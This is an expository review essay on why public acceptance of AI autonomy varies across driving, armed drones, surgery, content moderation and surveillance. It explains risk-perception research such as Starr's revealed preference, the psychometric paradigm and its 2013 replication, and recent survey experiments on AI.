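# Why acceptable AI autonomy differs by domain, and what the psychology of risk perception explains

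## Levels of AI autonomy and what counts as an acceptable risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) now steers cars, helps aim weapons, assists in diagnosis and surgery, and removes posts from social media. People will let a machine do more of this work alone in some fields than in others. Risk perception, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge danger, offers one explanation. It developed in the 1970s around technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides, when public fears of technology puzzled industrialists and regulators.

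An AI system that is correct 99% of the time could drive a car, fly an armed drone, operate on a patient, moderate a social network or carry out police surveillance with no human in the loop, meaning that nobody approves its decisions or can step in. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) showed descriptions of this kind to 1,008 Americans in October 2022. They used a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several attributes of an option to measure how each affects people's judgments. The wording for autonomy and accuracy stayed the same across all five settings. People do seem to accept AI in some settings and reject it in others. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys mostly from North America and Europe and concluded that support for AI can vary widely with the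 domain and the task.

Acceptable autonomy differs by domain partly because the same error rate carries different risks. On a platform that screens a million posts a day, a 1% error rate means 10,000 wrong calls daily. In a hospital that performs 300 operations a year, it means three errors a year. A car that got 1% of its steering and braking decisions wrong would probably crash very quickly. Published accuracy figures also measure different things. Kreps and colleagues mention Facebook's claim to remove 99.8% of terrorism-related content before users flag it, as well as neural networks that detect cancer with 99.8% accuracy. The cancer figure measures correct diagnoses, while Facebook's measures whether it acted before users did, so a platform could score just as well while deleting many harmless posts. A person who reacts differently to "99% correct" in two settings is therefore not necessarily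 making a mistake.

### What "full autonomy" means in each field

An AI's level of autonomy is how much of a decision or action it carries out without a human approving it or being able to step in. The simplest scale, used by Kreps and colleagues, has three levels: a human does everything, control can switch between human and machine, or the machine has full responsibility. This scale is coarse, but unlike specialists' own scales, it fits every field.

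SAE International, an engineering body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but the person at the wheel must take over when the system asks. At Level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within the conditions its makers designed it for, such as the streets of one city. Only a Level 5 car can drive itself on every road a human driver could manage. Engineers therefore class a driverless taxi as Level 4, one level below full autonomy, although it seems fully autonomous to its passenger.

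Surgical roboticists have proposed a similar scale, from a robot that follows the surgeon's hands to one that plans and performs an entire operation. Military writers instead classify weapons by the human's role. A person "in the loop" approves each strike, a person "on the loop" can veto one, and with the human "out of the loop" the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. Content moderation has no numbered scale in general use. The important distinction there is between software that flags a post for a human reviewer and software that removes it directly, in which case a human may see it only if the user appeals.

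The highest levels of these scales are not equivalent. A moderator can restore a wrongly deleted post, but no one can undo a missile strike. A fully autonomous surgical robot would presumably still work with doctors nearby, and a commander still chooses to launch a fully autonomous weapon. Survey respondents may know little about these differences. Kreps and colleagues suspected that some of their respondents thought drones used more AI than they actually do.

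### Acceptance, trust and use

Acceptance here means a person's stated support for a use of AI. It differs from trust, which Kreps and colleagues describe as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to a technology, based on a judgment that intentions or values are similar. It also differs from use, which is what people do when the technology is available to them.

Kreps and colleagues asked about support and trust separately and found that support was higher than trust in every domain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap ranged from 0.045 for content moderation to 0.059 for police surveillance, or roughly a fifth of a point on the five-point scale that respondents used. They call this a "trust paradox", though "paradox" may be too strong, since many people vote for politicians they don't much trust. Because the gap is small and nearly constant, the domains rank in much the same order on both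 questions.

People's use of a technology can differ from their attitudes toward it. Kreps and colleagues give the example of social media, which people use heavily while worrying about privacy and misinformation. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found that people may avoid a beneficial system because it is opaque or because they distrust the institution behind it, but may also rely too heavily on a system that performs badly. Surveys are therefore an unreliable guide to how many people will ride in driverless taxis, and high ridership would not be enough to show that the public approves of them.

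There is still a practical reason to work mainly with acceptance, because stated support is the only measure that all four fields share. A civilian can decide whether to ride in an autonomous car, and sometimes whether to let a robot operate. But hardly any civilians ever decide whether to use an autonomous weapon, and people whose posts are removed did not choose the software that does it. Stated support captures opinion more than feeling or conduct, as does most of the wider literature. Dreksler and colleagues worked with a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI and found that the vast majority were about what people think, rather than how they feel or what they do.

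### Perceived, estimated and acceptable risk

"Risk" has at least three meanings in these debates. Two of them are estimated risk, a technical figure such as the number of deaths an activity causes in an average year, and perceived risk, which is how dangerous people judge the activity to be. These two can differ sharply. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) point out in *What makes risk acceptable?* that car crashes kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe.

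Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that laypeople asked to estimate annual deaths gave answers somewhat like the technical estimates. When asked about "risk", laypeople gave answers that differed from their own death estimates, because they also weighed such things as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Experts' judgments of risk stayed close to expected deaths. Some disagreements between experts and the public may therefore be about what "risk" means rather than the numbers, and better statistics would not resolve them.

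Acceptable risk is the level at which people would not want an activity made any safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber told their participants that the ideal risk is zero, and that a risk is acceptable when it is "good enough", meaning that reducing it further would require sacrificing more than the added safety is worth. For example, lower speed limits would save lives, but they would also slow travel. Under this definition, people have to consider an activity's benefits as well as its danger to decide how much of the activity to give up for safety.

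Fox-Glassman and Weber restate a simple model of this trade-off, which Weber and two colleagues published in 2002:

RT(X) = PB(X) − b · PR(X)

RT is a person's readiness to take the risky option X, PB is its perceived benefit, PR is its perceived risk, and the weight b is the person's general attitude to risk. Suppose someone with b = 1 rates the risk of two AI systems at 4 each and their benefits at 6 and 3. RT is then 6 − 4 = 2 for the first system and 3 − 4 = −1 for the second. The model keeps b constant for each person across domains, so a person's readiness varies only with the benefits and risks they perceive in each domain. Someone can therefore welcome AI in surgery and reject it in weapons without being inconsistent.

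The model describes risks that people take themselves, but benefits also seem to weigh heavily when people judge technologies that society permits. *Social Influence, Risk and Benefit Perceptions, and the Acceptability of Risky Energy Technologies* (2020) reports a survey of 948 people about nuclear power and shale gas. For nuclear power, acceptability rose with perceived benefit (a standardised weight of 0.64) about twice as strongly as it fell with perceived risk (−0.30). For shale gas, the weights were 0.56 and −0.39. These associations may not be causal, since people who already like a technology may overstate its benefits and understate its dangers. Still, a study of AI that asked only about danger could well miss the stronger predictor of acceptability.

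Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the alternatives, because people accept an option and its risk together. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that every acceptable-risk problem is a choice between options, so no "single all-purpose number" expresses acceptable risk for a society. A surgical robot that fails once in a hundred operations is a poor choice if a surgeon who fails once in two hundred is available. The same robot might be an excellent choice on a polar station with no surgeon.

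### Revealed and expressed preference

Even if no single level of acceptable risk applies everywhere, a regulator still has to find one for the case at hand. Researchers have tried two main ways of learning from the public what that level should be.

The revealed-preference method infers acceptable risk from the risks that society already tolerates. Its classic statement is by Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, reasoned that society arrives at tolerable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so that accident records should show where those balances lie. Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and then plotted the risks of several common activities against their estimated benefits. Two of the results became famous. The public appeared to tolerate risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about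 1,000 times greater than from involuntary ones of equal benefit, such as food preservatives. And tolerated risk (R) appeared to rise with roughly the cube of benefit (B):

R ∝ B³

If that held, an activity with twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous before people objected.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted the curves to the same data and could not reproduce Starr's numbers. For voluntary activities they found an exponent of 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary activities it was about 6, but that curve rested on only three points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power) after they dropped natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. They could not reproduce the mining result either, because once they subtracted $2.00 an hour as pay for ordinary work, the remaining wage rose roughly linearly with risk.

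Curves with such different exponents cross, so they yield no fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, each doubling of benefit would shrink the ratio nearly twentyfold. The benefit figures were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. If tolerated risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit goes with a thousandfold change in tolerated risk, as large as the gap Starr reported. Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio speculative, but they thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in what people accept. Their criticism therefore undermines Starr's factor of 1,000 but not his broader finding that people accept more risk when it is voluntary.

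Starr claimed less for his paper than many later readers supposed. After the biologist Joshua Lederberg criticised it in a newspaper column, Starr wrote to him in January 1970, stressing the paper's "approximate and exploratory nature" and denying that he had tried to establish or advocate any criteria of social value.

A deeper problem with the revealed-preference method is that accident records show how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people believed it to be when they tolerated it. People also sometimes tolerate a risk without having chosen it. Kreps and colleagues put the share of new vehicles with some driver-assistance function at about 92%. Buyers have little choice when nearly every new car has the function, so this figure is weaker evidence of broad acceptance of AI in cars than it appears on a revealed-preference reading. For autonomous weapons or surgical robots, there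 is barely any record to study.

The expressed-preference method determines what risk is acceptable by asking people. Doubts about Starr's assumptions led Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues to use it in 1978, with questionnaires in which people rated many hazards on set scales. Most of what researchers know about public judgments of AI autonomy also comes from asking people, and it leaves two questions open. The first is whether judgments differ between cars, weapons, medicine and content moderation because of the qualities people perceive in each hazard, the benefits they expect, or something about AI that a theory built on power plants and pesticides does not cover. The second is whether safety standards should follow these differences once they are explained, or hold every system to the same measure of expected harm.

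## How psychologists measure perceived and acceptable risk

In 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon "How safe is safe enough?" The participants were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. The League was fairly liberal and environmentally minded, so the sample did not represent the US population. Participants judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Psychologists call this method, a questionnaire followed by statistical analysis of the ratings, the psychometric paradigm. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with the same 30 items and nearly the same wording, so their version shows how the procedure works and which original results lasted.

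### The questionnaire

Each participant starts by judging either the risks or the benefits of the 30 items, but never both. People in the risk group consider only the chance of dying, but they count everyone an activity might kill. For electricity, that includes miners who dig coal for power stations and people killed by electric shocks. People in the benefit group consider jobs, money, enjoyment and health, including indirect benefits such as swimsuit sales from swimming, and ignore the dangers.

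Both groups first rank the items and then give them numbers. The lowest item gets a 10, and participants score the others in proportion to it, so a 20 means twice as risky. The scale has no upper limit and no unit, so a score of 50 doesn't correspond to any particular number of deaths a year.

Participants then say whether each item "could be riskier", is "presently acceptable" or is "too risky". Those who answer "could be riskier" also say how many times riskier it could be and still be acceptable, and those who answer "too risky" say how many times safer it would have to become. The researchers convert each answer into a risk adjustment factor, the number of times safer the item must become to be acceptable. "Ten times safer" gives a factor of 10, "presently acceptable" gives 1, and "could be twice as risky" gives ½.

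To average the answers, Fox-Glassman and Weber used the geometric mean, which multiplies all the answers together and then takes a root. This keeps a few extreme demands from swamping the rest. If three people answer 1, 1 and 1,000, the ordinary average is 334 and the geometric mean is 10. A simple division then gives the level of risk that people would accept:

Acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ risk adjustment factor

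In 2013, the risk group gave motor vehicles a perceived risk of 50 and an adjustment factor of 7.9, so the acceptable risk was 50 / 7.9 = 6.3. The same people scored food colouring at 17, which means they wanted cars to be nearly three times safer than they thought food colouring was. Probably nobody meant this literally. For pesticides, a perceived risk of 31 and a factor of 0.7 gave an acceptable risk of about 44, which was higher than the risk people thought pesticides already posed.

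The last part of the questionnaire has nine seven-point scales, which describe the character of a risk rather than its size:

- **Voluntariness:** people take on the risk by choice (1) or involuntarily (7).
- **Immediacy:** death or injury comes at once (1) or later (7).
- **Knowledge among those exposed:** the people at risk know the risk precisely (1) or don't know it (7).
- **Scientific knowledge:** science knows the risk precisely (1) or doesn't know it (7).
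- **Control:** an exposed person cannot (1) or can (7) avoid death or serious injury through personal skill or diligence.
- **Newness:** the risk is new (1) or old and familiar (7).
- **Chronic or catastrophic:** the risk kills people one at a time (1) or in large numbers at once (7).
- **Common or dread:** people have learned to live with the risk calmly (1) or dread it at gut level (7).
- **Severity:** a mishap is certain not to be fatal (1) or certain to be fatal (7).

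On most of these scales 7 is the worrying end, but on control and newness it is the reassuring one.

### From nine scales to two factors

Averaging the ratings produces a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each scale. Many of the scales overlap. For example, people tend to think they can control the risks they choose. Correlations measure this overlap on a range from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that two scales rise and fall together, a value near −1 means that one rises as the other falls, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. In the 2013 data, the correlation between voluntariness and control was −0.80. It is negative only because high numbers mean "involuntary" on one scale and "controllable" on the other.

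Factor analysis condenses such a table. A teacher with marks for 30 pupils in nine subjects might notice that pupils who do well in algebra mostly do well in physics too, and that those who do well in French mostly do well in history. The teacher could then replace each pupil's nine marks with two numbers, one for science and one for the humanities, and lose little information. Similarly, a computer finds the weighted combination of the nine scales that best captures the differences between the 30 hazards. This combination is the first factor. The computer then finds a second combination, unrelated to the first, that best captures the remaining differences.

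Each scale has a "loading" on each factor, which is the correlation between the two. Squaring a loading gives the share of that scale's variation that the factor accounts for. In the replication, the nine scales' squared loadings on the second factor average 0.37 (3.31 / 9), so this factor accounts for 37% of the variation in the ratings. The first factor accounts for another 47%, bringing the total to 84%. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that a third factor would have added only 6%.

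Researchers name each factor by looking at which characteristics load on it. In the 2013 data, the first factor, called unknown risk, is associated with risks that are unknown to the people exposed (a loading of 0.98), new, less well understood by scientists and delayed in their effects. The second, called dread risk, is associated with gut-level dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88 after reversing the scale) and large numbers of deaths at once (0.85). It is less strongly associated with fatal and involuntary risks.

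Fischhoff and colleagues found a somewhat different division in 1978. Their first factor was much larger than their second (59% against 21%) and included lack of control and much of dread and catastrophe. The second factor was mostly about whether a mishap would be fatal. In later work by the same researchers, lack of control was part of the dread factor, as it was again in 2013. "Dread risk" is therefore a convenient label for qualities that usually occur together, but researchers can't assume that control and dread will always do so with AI systems.

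In *Rating the Risks*, the original research team also questioned students, members of a community-service club called the Active Club, and professional risk experts. All four groups gave similar average ratings on the nine scales, and the same two factors appeared in each. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. Respondents rated X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreadful.

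The groups differed in how closely their risk judgments followed technical estimates of annual deaths. The correlation was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League members, 0.50 for the students and 0.56 for the club members. The experts' risk judgments were also unrelated to any of the nine scales. Among the League members and students, four other judgments predicted perceived risk almost perfectly: how much they dreaded a hazard, how lethal they thought a mishap would be, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

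Dread can also rest on beliefs about how many people a technology could kill. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against such an accident in the following year. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths has a reason to be frightened, even if the expectation is wrong. An engineer could use evidence to dispute that number more easily than a gut reaction.

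Factor analysis can also find only the dimensions that the rating scales cover. Slovic and colleagues describe an alternative used by the psychologists Johnson and Tversky, who asked people how similar two hazards were. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual scales were very different from theirs. Johnson and Tversky suggested that such resemblances may shape reactions to new risks, and that the similarity between nuclear power and nuclear war might underlie much of the debate about reactors. Reactions to a new AI system could likewise depend on whether it reminds people of something they already fear.

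### What held up in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited their participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. After they removed eight people who had clearly not read the instructions, 75 remained: 33 who had rated risks and 42 who had rated benefits. The participants were more varied than the League members, though they also leaned left.

The order in which people ranked the hazards had changed little in 35 years. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit, where 1 would mean an identical order. People ranked handguns, nuclear power and smoking as the riskiest, and food colouring, preservatives, contraceptives and vaccinations among the safest. As in 1978, perceived risk was almost unrelated to perceived benefit.

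The two factors also predicted perceived risk well, with an adjusted R² of 0.60. This means they accounted for about 60% of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, after a small deduction for each predictor used. That is respectable for a model with only two predictors. It is also more useful than the 84% above, which measures how well the two factors summarise the nine scales but not whether those scales explain perceived risk.

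The model for acceptable risk had an adjusted R² of only 0.21, and adding perceived benefit didn't improve it. Part of the problem is the formula for acceptable risk, which has perceived risk as its numerator. Anything that makes a hazard seem more dangerous therefore also raises its "acceptable" risk, unless people demand proportionally more safety. In 1978 they did, and the correlation between perceived risk and the adjustment factor was 0.66 among participants who had rated risks and 0.75 among those who had rated benefits. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them.

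The results for single items therefore look odd. A regulator who took them at face value would tighten the rules on skiing but not on handguns. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, but an adjustment factor of about 1, so they also had the highest acceptable risk. Skiing had a perceived risk of only 29, but the risk group wanted it to be 12.1 times safer, which gave it the lowest acceptable risk on the list.

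The link may have disappeared for several reasons. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that many of the 30 activities had become safer since the 1970s, and that the League members may have had stricter standards. The share of judgments that an activity should be safer fell from 50% to about 26%, while the share that its current risk was acceptable rose from 40% to 66%. Participants' political views may also have affected their answers. The instructions told them that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as legislation to restrict the activity, and a person can think handguns very dangerous and still oppose such a law.

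The adjustment factor is also imprecise. People agreed less about it than about risks or benefits, and two groups who answered the same question gave motor vehicles factors of 7.9 and 4.7. A difference this large isn't surprising with groups of 33 and 42 people, but using 4.7 instead of 7.9 would raise the acceptable risk of cars from 6.3 to about 10.5.

People's sense of danger is still related to what they want from regulators. In earlier studies, Slovic and colleagues had found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risk reduced and the more they favoured strict regulation. But the replication means that researchers can't infer how much safety people will demand of an AI system from how risky it seems to them, so it is better to ask about acceptance directly.

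### Do people fear the unknown?

In the replication, perceived risk rose with dread but fell with unknown risk, and the two effects were about the same size. People tended to see hazards they understood well as more dangerous than hazards they understood poorly, which suggests that "people fear the unknown" is not an accurate summary of this research.

Fox-Glassman and Weber got an even stranger result when they put all nine scales into one regression, which estimates how much perceived risk changes when a hazard moves one step on one scale while the other eight stay the same. The model fitted very well, with an adjusted R² of 0.82. As one would expect, perceived risk rose by 14.4 points for each step towards newness and 10.2 for each step towards involuntary exposure. But it also rose by 14.7 points for each step towards more control and 17.3 for each step towards better knowledge among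 the people exposed. Dread and severity, the only scales that had correlated significantly with perceived risk in 1978, had no significant effect in this regression.

The choice of hazards probably explains much of this result. The six riskiest items were handguns, nuclear power, smoking, fire fighting, police work and motor vehicles. Apart from nuclear power, these are dangers that people know well and can do something about. The items whose risks people knew least about included food colouring, preservatives, vaccinations and antibiotics, which few people find terrifying. A list with more chemicals that are both obscure and deadly might have produced the opposite result.

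The overlaps between the scales also make the estimate for control less reliable. Isolating the effect of control ideally requires pairs of hazards that differ in control but are alike on the other eight scales. The 30 everyday activities include hardly any such pairs, so the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It doesn't establish that giving people control of a car makes the car seem more dangerous to them. The regression does show that control and knowledge do not consistently make hazards seem less risky.

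Ratings of nuclear power suggest that ignorance was not the main source of people's fear of it. In 1978 it stood far apart from the other items on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth out of 30 on unknown risk, but it still had the highest dread rating, 5.28 out of 7, and people still rated it the second most dangerous item.

The slogan is defensible only as a narrower claim, that newness may add to perceived risk when other things are equal. These data give little reason to think a company can calm the public by explaining how its AI works. They don't rule it out, though, because they mostly compare different hazards and don't follow individuals as they learn about one.

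### Cars and surgery with humans in charge

Before asking how people react when an AI takes over a task, it helps to know how they see the task when humans do it. The list from 1978 includes two of the relevant activities, motor vehicles and surgery. These are the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected in 2013, when both were almost entirely in human hands:

| Scale | Motor vehicles | Surgery | Average of all 30 items |
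|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness (7 = involuntary) | 3.04 | 3.99 | 2.85 |
| Immediacy (7 = delayed) | 2.23 | 2.96 | 3.59 |
| Knowledge among those exposed (7 = not known) | 2.14 | 2.78 | 2.99 |
| Scientific knowledge (7 = not known) | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| Control (7 = controllable) | 4.41 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Newness (7 = old) | 5.70 | 4.90 | 5.33 |
| Chronic or catastrophic (7 = catastrophic) | 4.10 | 2.28 | 3.19 |
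| Common or dread (7 = dread) | 2.56 | 4.58 | 2.84 |
| Severity (7 = certain to be fatal) | 4.68 | 4.65 | 4.16 |

The largest differences are in dread, control and catastrophic potential. People think calmly about driving and feel they can do a fair amount to avoid a crash. Surgery frightens them much more, and they feel they have little control over it, which makes sense because a patient under anaesthetic can't do anything. An operation can kill only one patient at a time, though. People thought a mishap was about equally likely to be fatal in both cases.

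These baselines suggest that automation would change driving and surgery in different ways. A self-driving car takes away control that drivers believe they have, while a surgical robot takes control from the surgeon, and patients had little to begin with. If people object to losing personal control, they should object more to the car. Dread, if that is what they react to, would count more against surgery, which they already dread more than driving, and an unfamiliar machine could add to it.

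The baselines also show that people can dread one activity more than another yet want less added safety for it. The risk group gave motor vehicles and surgery similar risk scores (50 and 45), but wanted cars to be 7.9 times safer and surgery only 3.4 times safer. Their acceptable risk for surgery was therefore 13.4, about twice the figure for cars, even though people dread surgery more. The benefit group rated surgery as more beneficial than cars (75 against 60), which may partly explain the difference, although benefit didn't predict acceptable risk across the whole list.

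The other two fields have no such baseline. Nothing on the list resembles content moderation, and the nearest thing to a military weapon is the handgun. Handguns scored 4.92 on control and 4.36 on dread, but they are a poor stand-in for drones because a gun owner can lock the weapon away, while a person under a drone can do very little.

### Generative AI among digital hazards

AI was not on the 1978 list either, but researchers have since applied the same method to it. Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 300 Italian-speaking workers in April 2025, 156 of them in information technology (IT) and 144 in other sectors. The participants rated seven digital hazards, first for overall risk and then on nine scales close to the original ones. The main change was that one scale asked how many people are exposed to a risk, instead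 of how many it kills at once. The researchers assigned five scales to dread and four to unknown risk in advance, checked that this grouping fitted the data acceptably, and averaged the ratings in each group. All scores run from 1 to 7:

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
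| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had by far the highest score for unknown risk and a middling score for dread. Yet participants rated only ordinary internet browsing as less risky overall. This fits the replication, in which people did not see poorly understood hazards as especially dangerous. The comparison with malware and phishing is a little unfair, however, because those are crimes or tools for committing them, while generative AI is a useful product that can go wrong.

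A better test is whether people who found generative AI more mysterious also found it more dangerous. Carbone and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between its unknown-risk score and its overall risk. Dread correlated with overall risk at 0.47, the highest for any of the seven hazards. The American results, which compared hazards rather than people, also suggest that dread is the better predictor of perceived risk.

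Technical expertise didn't make generative AI feel well understood either. The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by their patterns of answers. One group of 37 people, 78% of whom worked in IT, gave the other six hazards very low unknown-risk scores, between 1.98 and 2.93, but gave generative AI a 4.07.

The survey defined generative AI as software that creates text, images or videos, with ChatGPT and DALL·E among the examples. Such software can mislead or embarrass its user, but it doesn't steer a car or fire a missile, and the questionnaire didn't mention how much it might do without human approval. The scores therefore reflect how people saw one kind of AI product in 2025. Because the survey never varied the AI's job, the scores can't show whether people would dread the same AI more in one job than in another.

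## Experiments that hold the AI constant and change the domain

In their conjoint experiment, Kreps and colleagues described the same AI in different jobs and found that the job made little difference. Other researchers asked about specific tasks, such as surgery by a robot with no doctor present, and found very large differences. Dread or loss of control can explain differences between domains only if those differences exist, so it matters which of these results is closer to the truth.

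### One AI in five settings

Kreps and colleagues varied the domain, autonomy and accuracy of each AI system, and who regulates it, which allowed 135 scenarios (5 × 3 × 3 × 3). The 1,008 respondents rated their support from 1 to 5, giving 5,040 ratings.

Each effect in the table is the difference in average support between scenarios with the level shown and scenarios with the comparison level, whatever their other attributes. The effects adjust for respondents' age, gender, politics and some other characteristics. An effect more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

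| Attribute | Level | Effect on support | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain (compared with cars) | Armed drones | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| | General surgery | +0.08 | 0.05 |
| | Police surveillance | +0.16 | 0.05 |
| | Content moderation | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Autonomy (compared with a human doing everything) | Control can switch between human and machine | +0.02 | 0.04 |
| | Full autonomy | −0.13 | 0.04 |
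| Accuracy (compared with 85%) | 90% | +0.11 | 0.04 |
| | 99% | +0.39 | 0.04 |
| Regulator (compared with users or communities) | Private industry | +0.02 | 0.04 |
| | Government agencies | +0.04 | 0.04 |

Accuracy mattered most. If the effects add up, support for a fully autonomous system that is right 99% of the time would be 0.26 points higher (0.39 − 0.13) than support for a human-controlled one that is right 85% of the time. The choice of regulator made no detectable difference.

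Only police surveillance differed reliably from cars, and people supported it more. This may be specific to the United States, since Kreps and colleagues note that surveys in Australia and the United Kingdom have found more scepticism about it. Support for armed drones, surgery and content moderation was statistically indistinguishable from support for cars, although a separate experiment in the same paper found lower support for content moderation.

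Support for drones and surgery was statistically indistinguishable from support for cars, and the study was large enough to rule out big average differences. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from cars, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.05 to 0.16 for drones and from −0.02 to 0.18 for surgery. Either average difference is therefore unlikely to be more than a fifth of a point. Age mattered about as much as domain. Support was 0.008 points lower for each additional year of age, so a 20-year age gap went with the same difference in support as the gap between police surveillance and cars. All four attributes together accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in support.

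### What the averages can hide

The −0.13 for full autonomy is an average over five domains, so these results don't show that people accept the same autonomy in each one. The average would also be −0.13 if full autonomy lowered support by 0.50 for surgery and 0.35 for drones, made no difference to police surveillance, and raised support by 0.10 each for cars and content moderation.

The domain effects have the same weakness, because they are averages over three levels of autonomy. If people strongly approved of surgery by humans but strongly disapproved of surgery by machines, the ratings would cancel out, and surgery would look like a domain people felt neutral about. A third of the scenarios also described a technology under full human control with no machine involvement, which is odd for a survey on AI.

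Acceptable autonomy differs by domain if the effect of autonomy depends on the domain, which statisticians call an interaction. Kreps and colleagues don't report this interaction, though they probably had enough data to detect a large one. Their 5,040 ratings divide into 15 combinations of domain and autonomy, with about 336 ratings each. A rough calculation, which ignores that each person gave several ratings, suggests that the effect of full autonomy would have to differ between two domains by about 0.25 points to stand out from chance. The differences in the example above would have been detectable, but subtler ones would not.

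Kreps and colleagues also found that support was about 0.16 points higher for shared control, where humans can override or interact with the machine, than for full autonomy. They write that people are also more willing to use a technology under shared control than under full human control, but that difference was only 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.04, so it is no evidence that people preferred a machine's help to none.

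### Varying autonomy and stakes together

Later surveys come closer to testing the interaction. In late 2023, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues, in *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, published in 2026, questioned 316 people in the UK and 323 in the Arab Gulf states. They varied automation (low or high) and what they called criticality, meaning how serious the consequences of an error would be. The low-criticality scenarios were about a cleaning robot and the high-criticality ones about a smart car. People rated their concern about risks and their belief that the AI could bring positive changes, both from 1 to 6:

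| Scenario | Risk, UK | Benefit, UK | Risk, Gulf | Benefit, Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot, low automation | 2.60 | 4.17 | 3.42 | 4.66 |
| Cleaning robot, high automation | 2.63 | 4.66 | 3.35 | 4.85 |
| Smart car, low automation | 4.44 | 3.68 | 4.06 | 4.47 |
| Smart car, high automation | 5.16 | 3.20 | 4.26 | 4.44 |

In the UK, more automation barely changed the perceived risk of the cleaning robot (+0.03) but clearly raised that of the car (+0.72). It also raised the perceived benefit of the robot (+0.49) and lowered that of the car (−0.48). Ethical concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.15 for the robot and by 1.31 for the car. British respondents therefore seem to have liked automation in the cleaning robot, where a mistake might leave some dust, but disliked it in the car, where a mistake might kill someone.

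The pattern in the Gulf was similar but much weaker. Automation raised the perceived risk of the car by 0.20 and lowered that of the robot by 0.07. Rahman and colleagues analysed each scenario separately and did not test whether the effect of automation differed between the two. Judging from the spread of the ratings, the British difference is too large to be due to chance, but the Gulf difference could be.

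Cleaning robots and cars differ in more than the consequences of an error. Many people enjoy driving but hardly anyone enjoys vacuuming, which could explain why automation adds to the benefits of cleaning robots but not of cars. A better-controlled test would keep the machine the same and vary only what could go wrong.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) made a similar comparison within one domain, the military, in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026 they asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three were lethal and three were not, and within each set the AI's role grew from supporting decisions to acting alone. Support fell as automation increased, and the drop from human involvement to full autonomy was larger for the lethal uses. An AI defence system that destroys enemy units without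 human intervention had the lowest average rating in every country, but that rating was below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the UK, at 3.89.

The wording may have exaggerated the contrast. Respondents read that no human would intervene in the lethal autonomous system, but they read only that its non-lethal counterpart was an AI system that "controls drones" to disrupt enemy communications. Some may have imagined a soldier supervising those drones. Still, the result agrees with the British one, and together they suggest that people mind autonomy more when mistakes can kill.

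In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) directly asked 289 American adults who had already used AI how much automation they wanted from AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on a user's behalf. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area. They wanted more automation in communication and travel, and less in mental health, physical health and professional work. This too is evidence of an interaction between autonomy and domain, because if autonomy had the same effect everywhere, people would want about the same amount of it everywhere.

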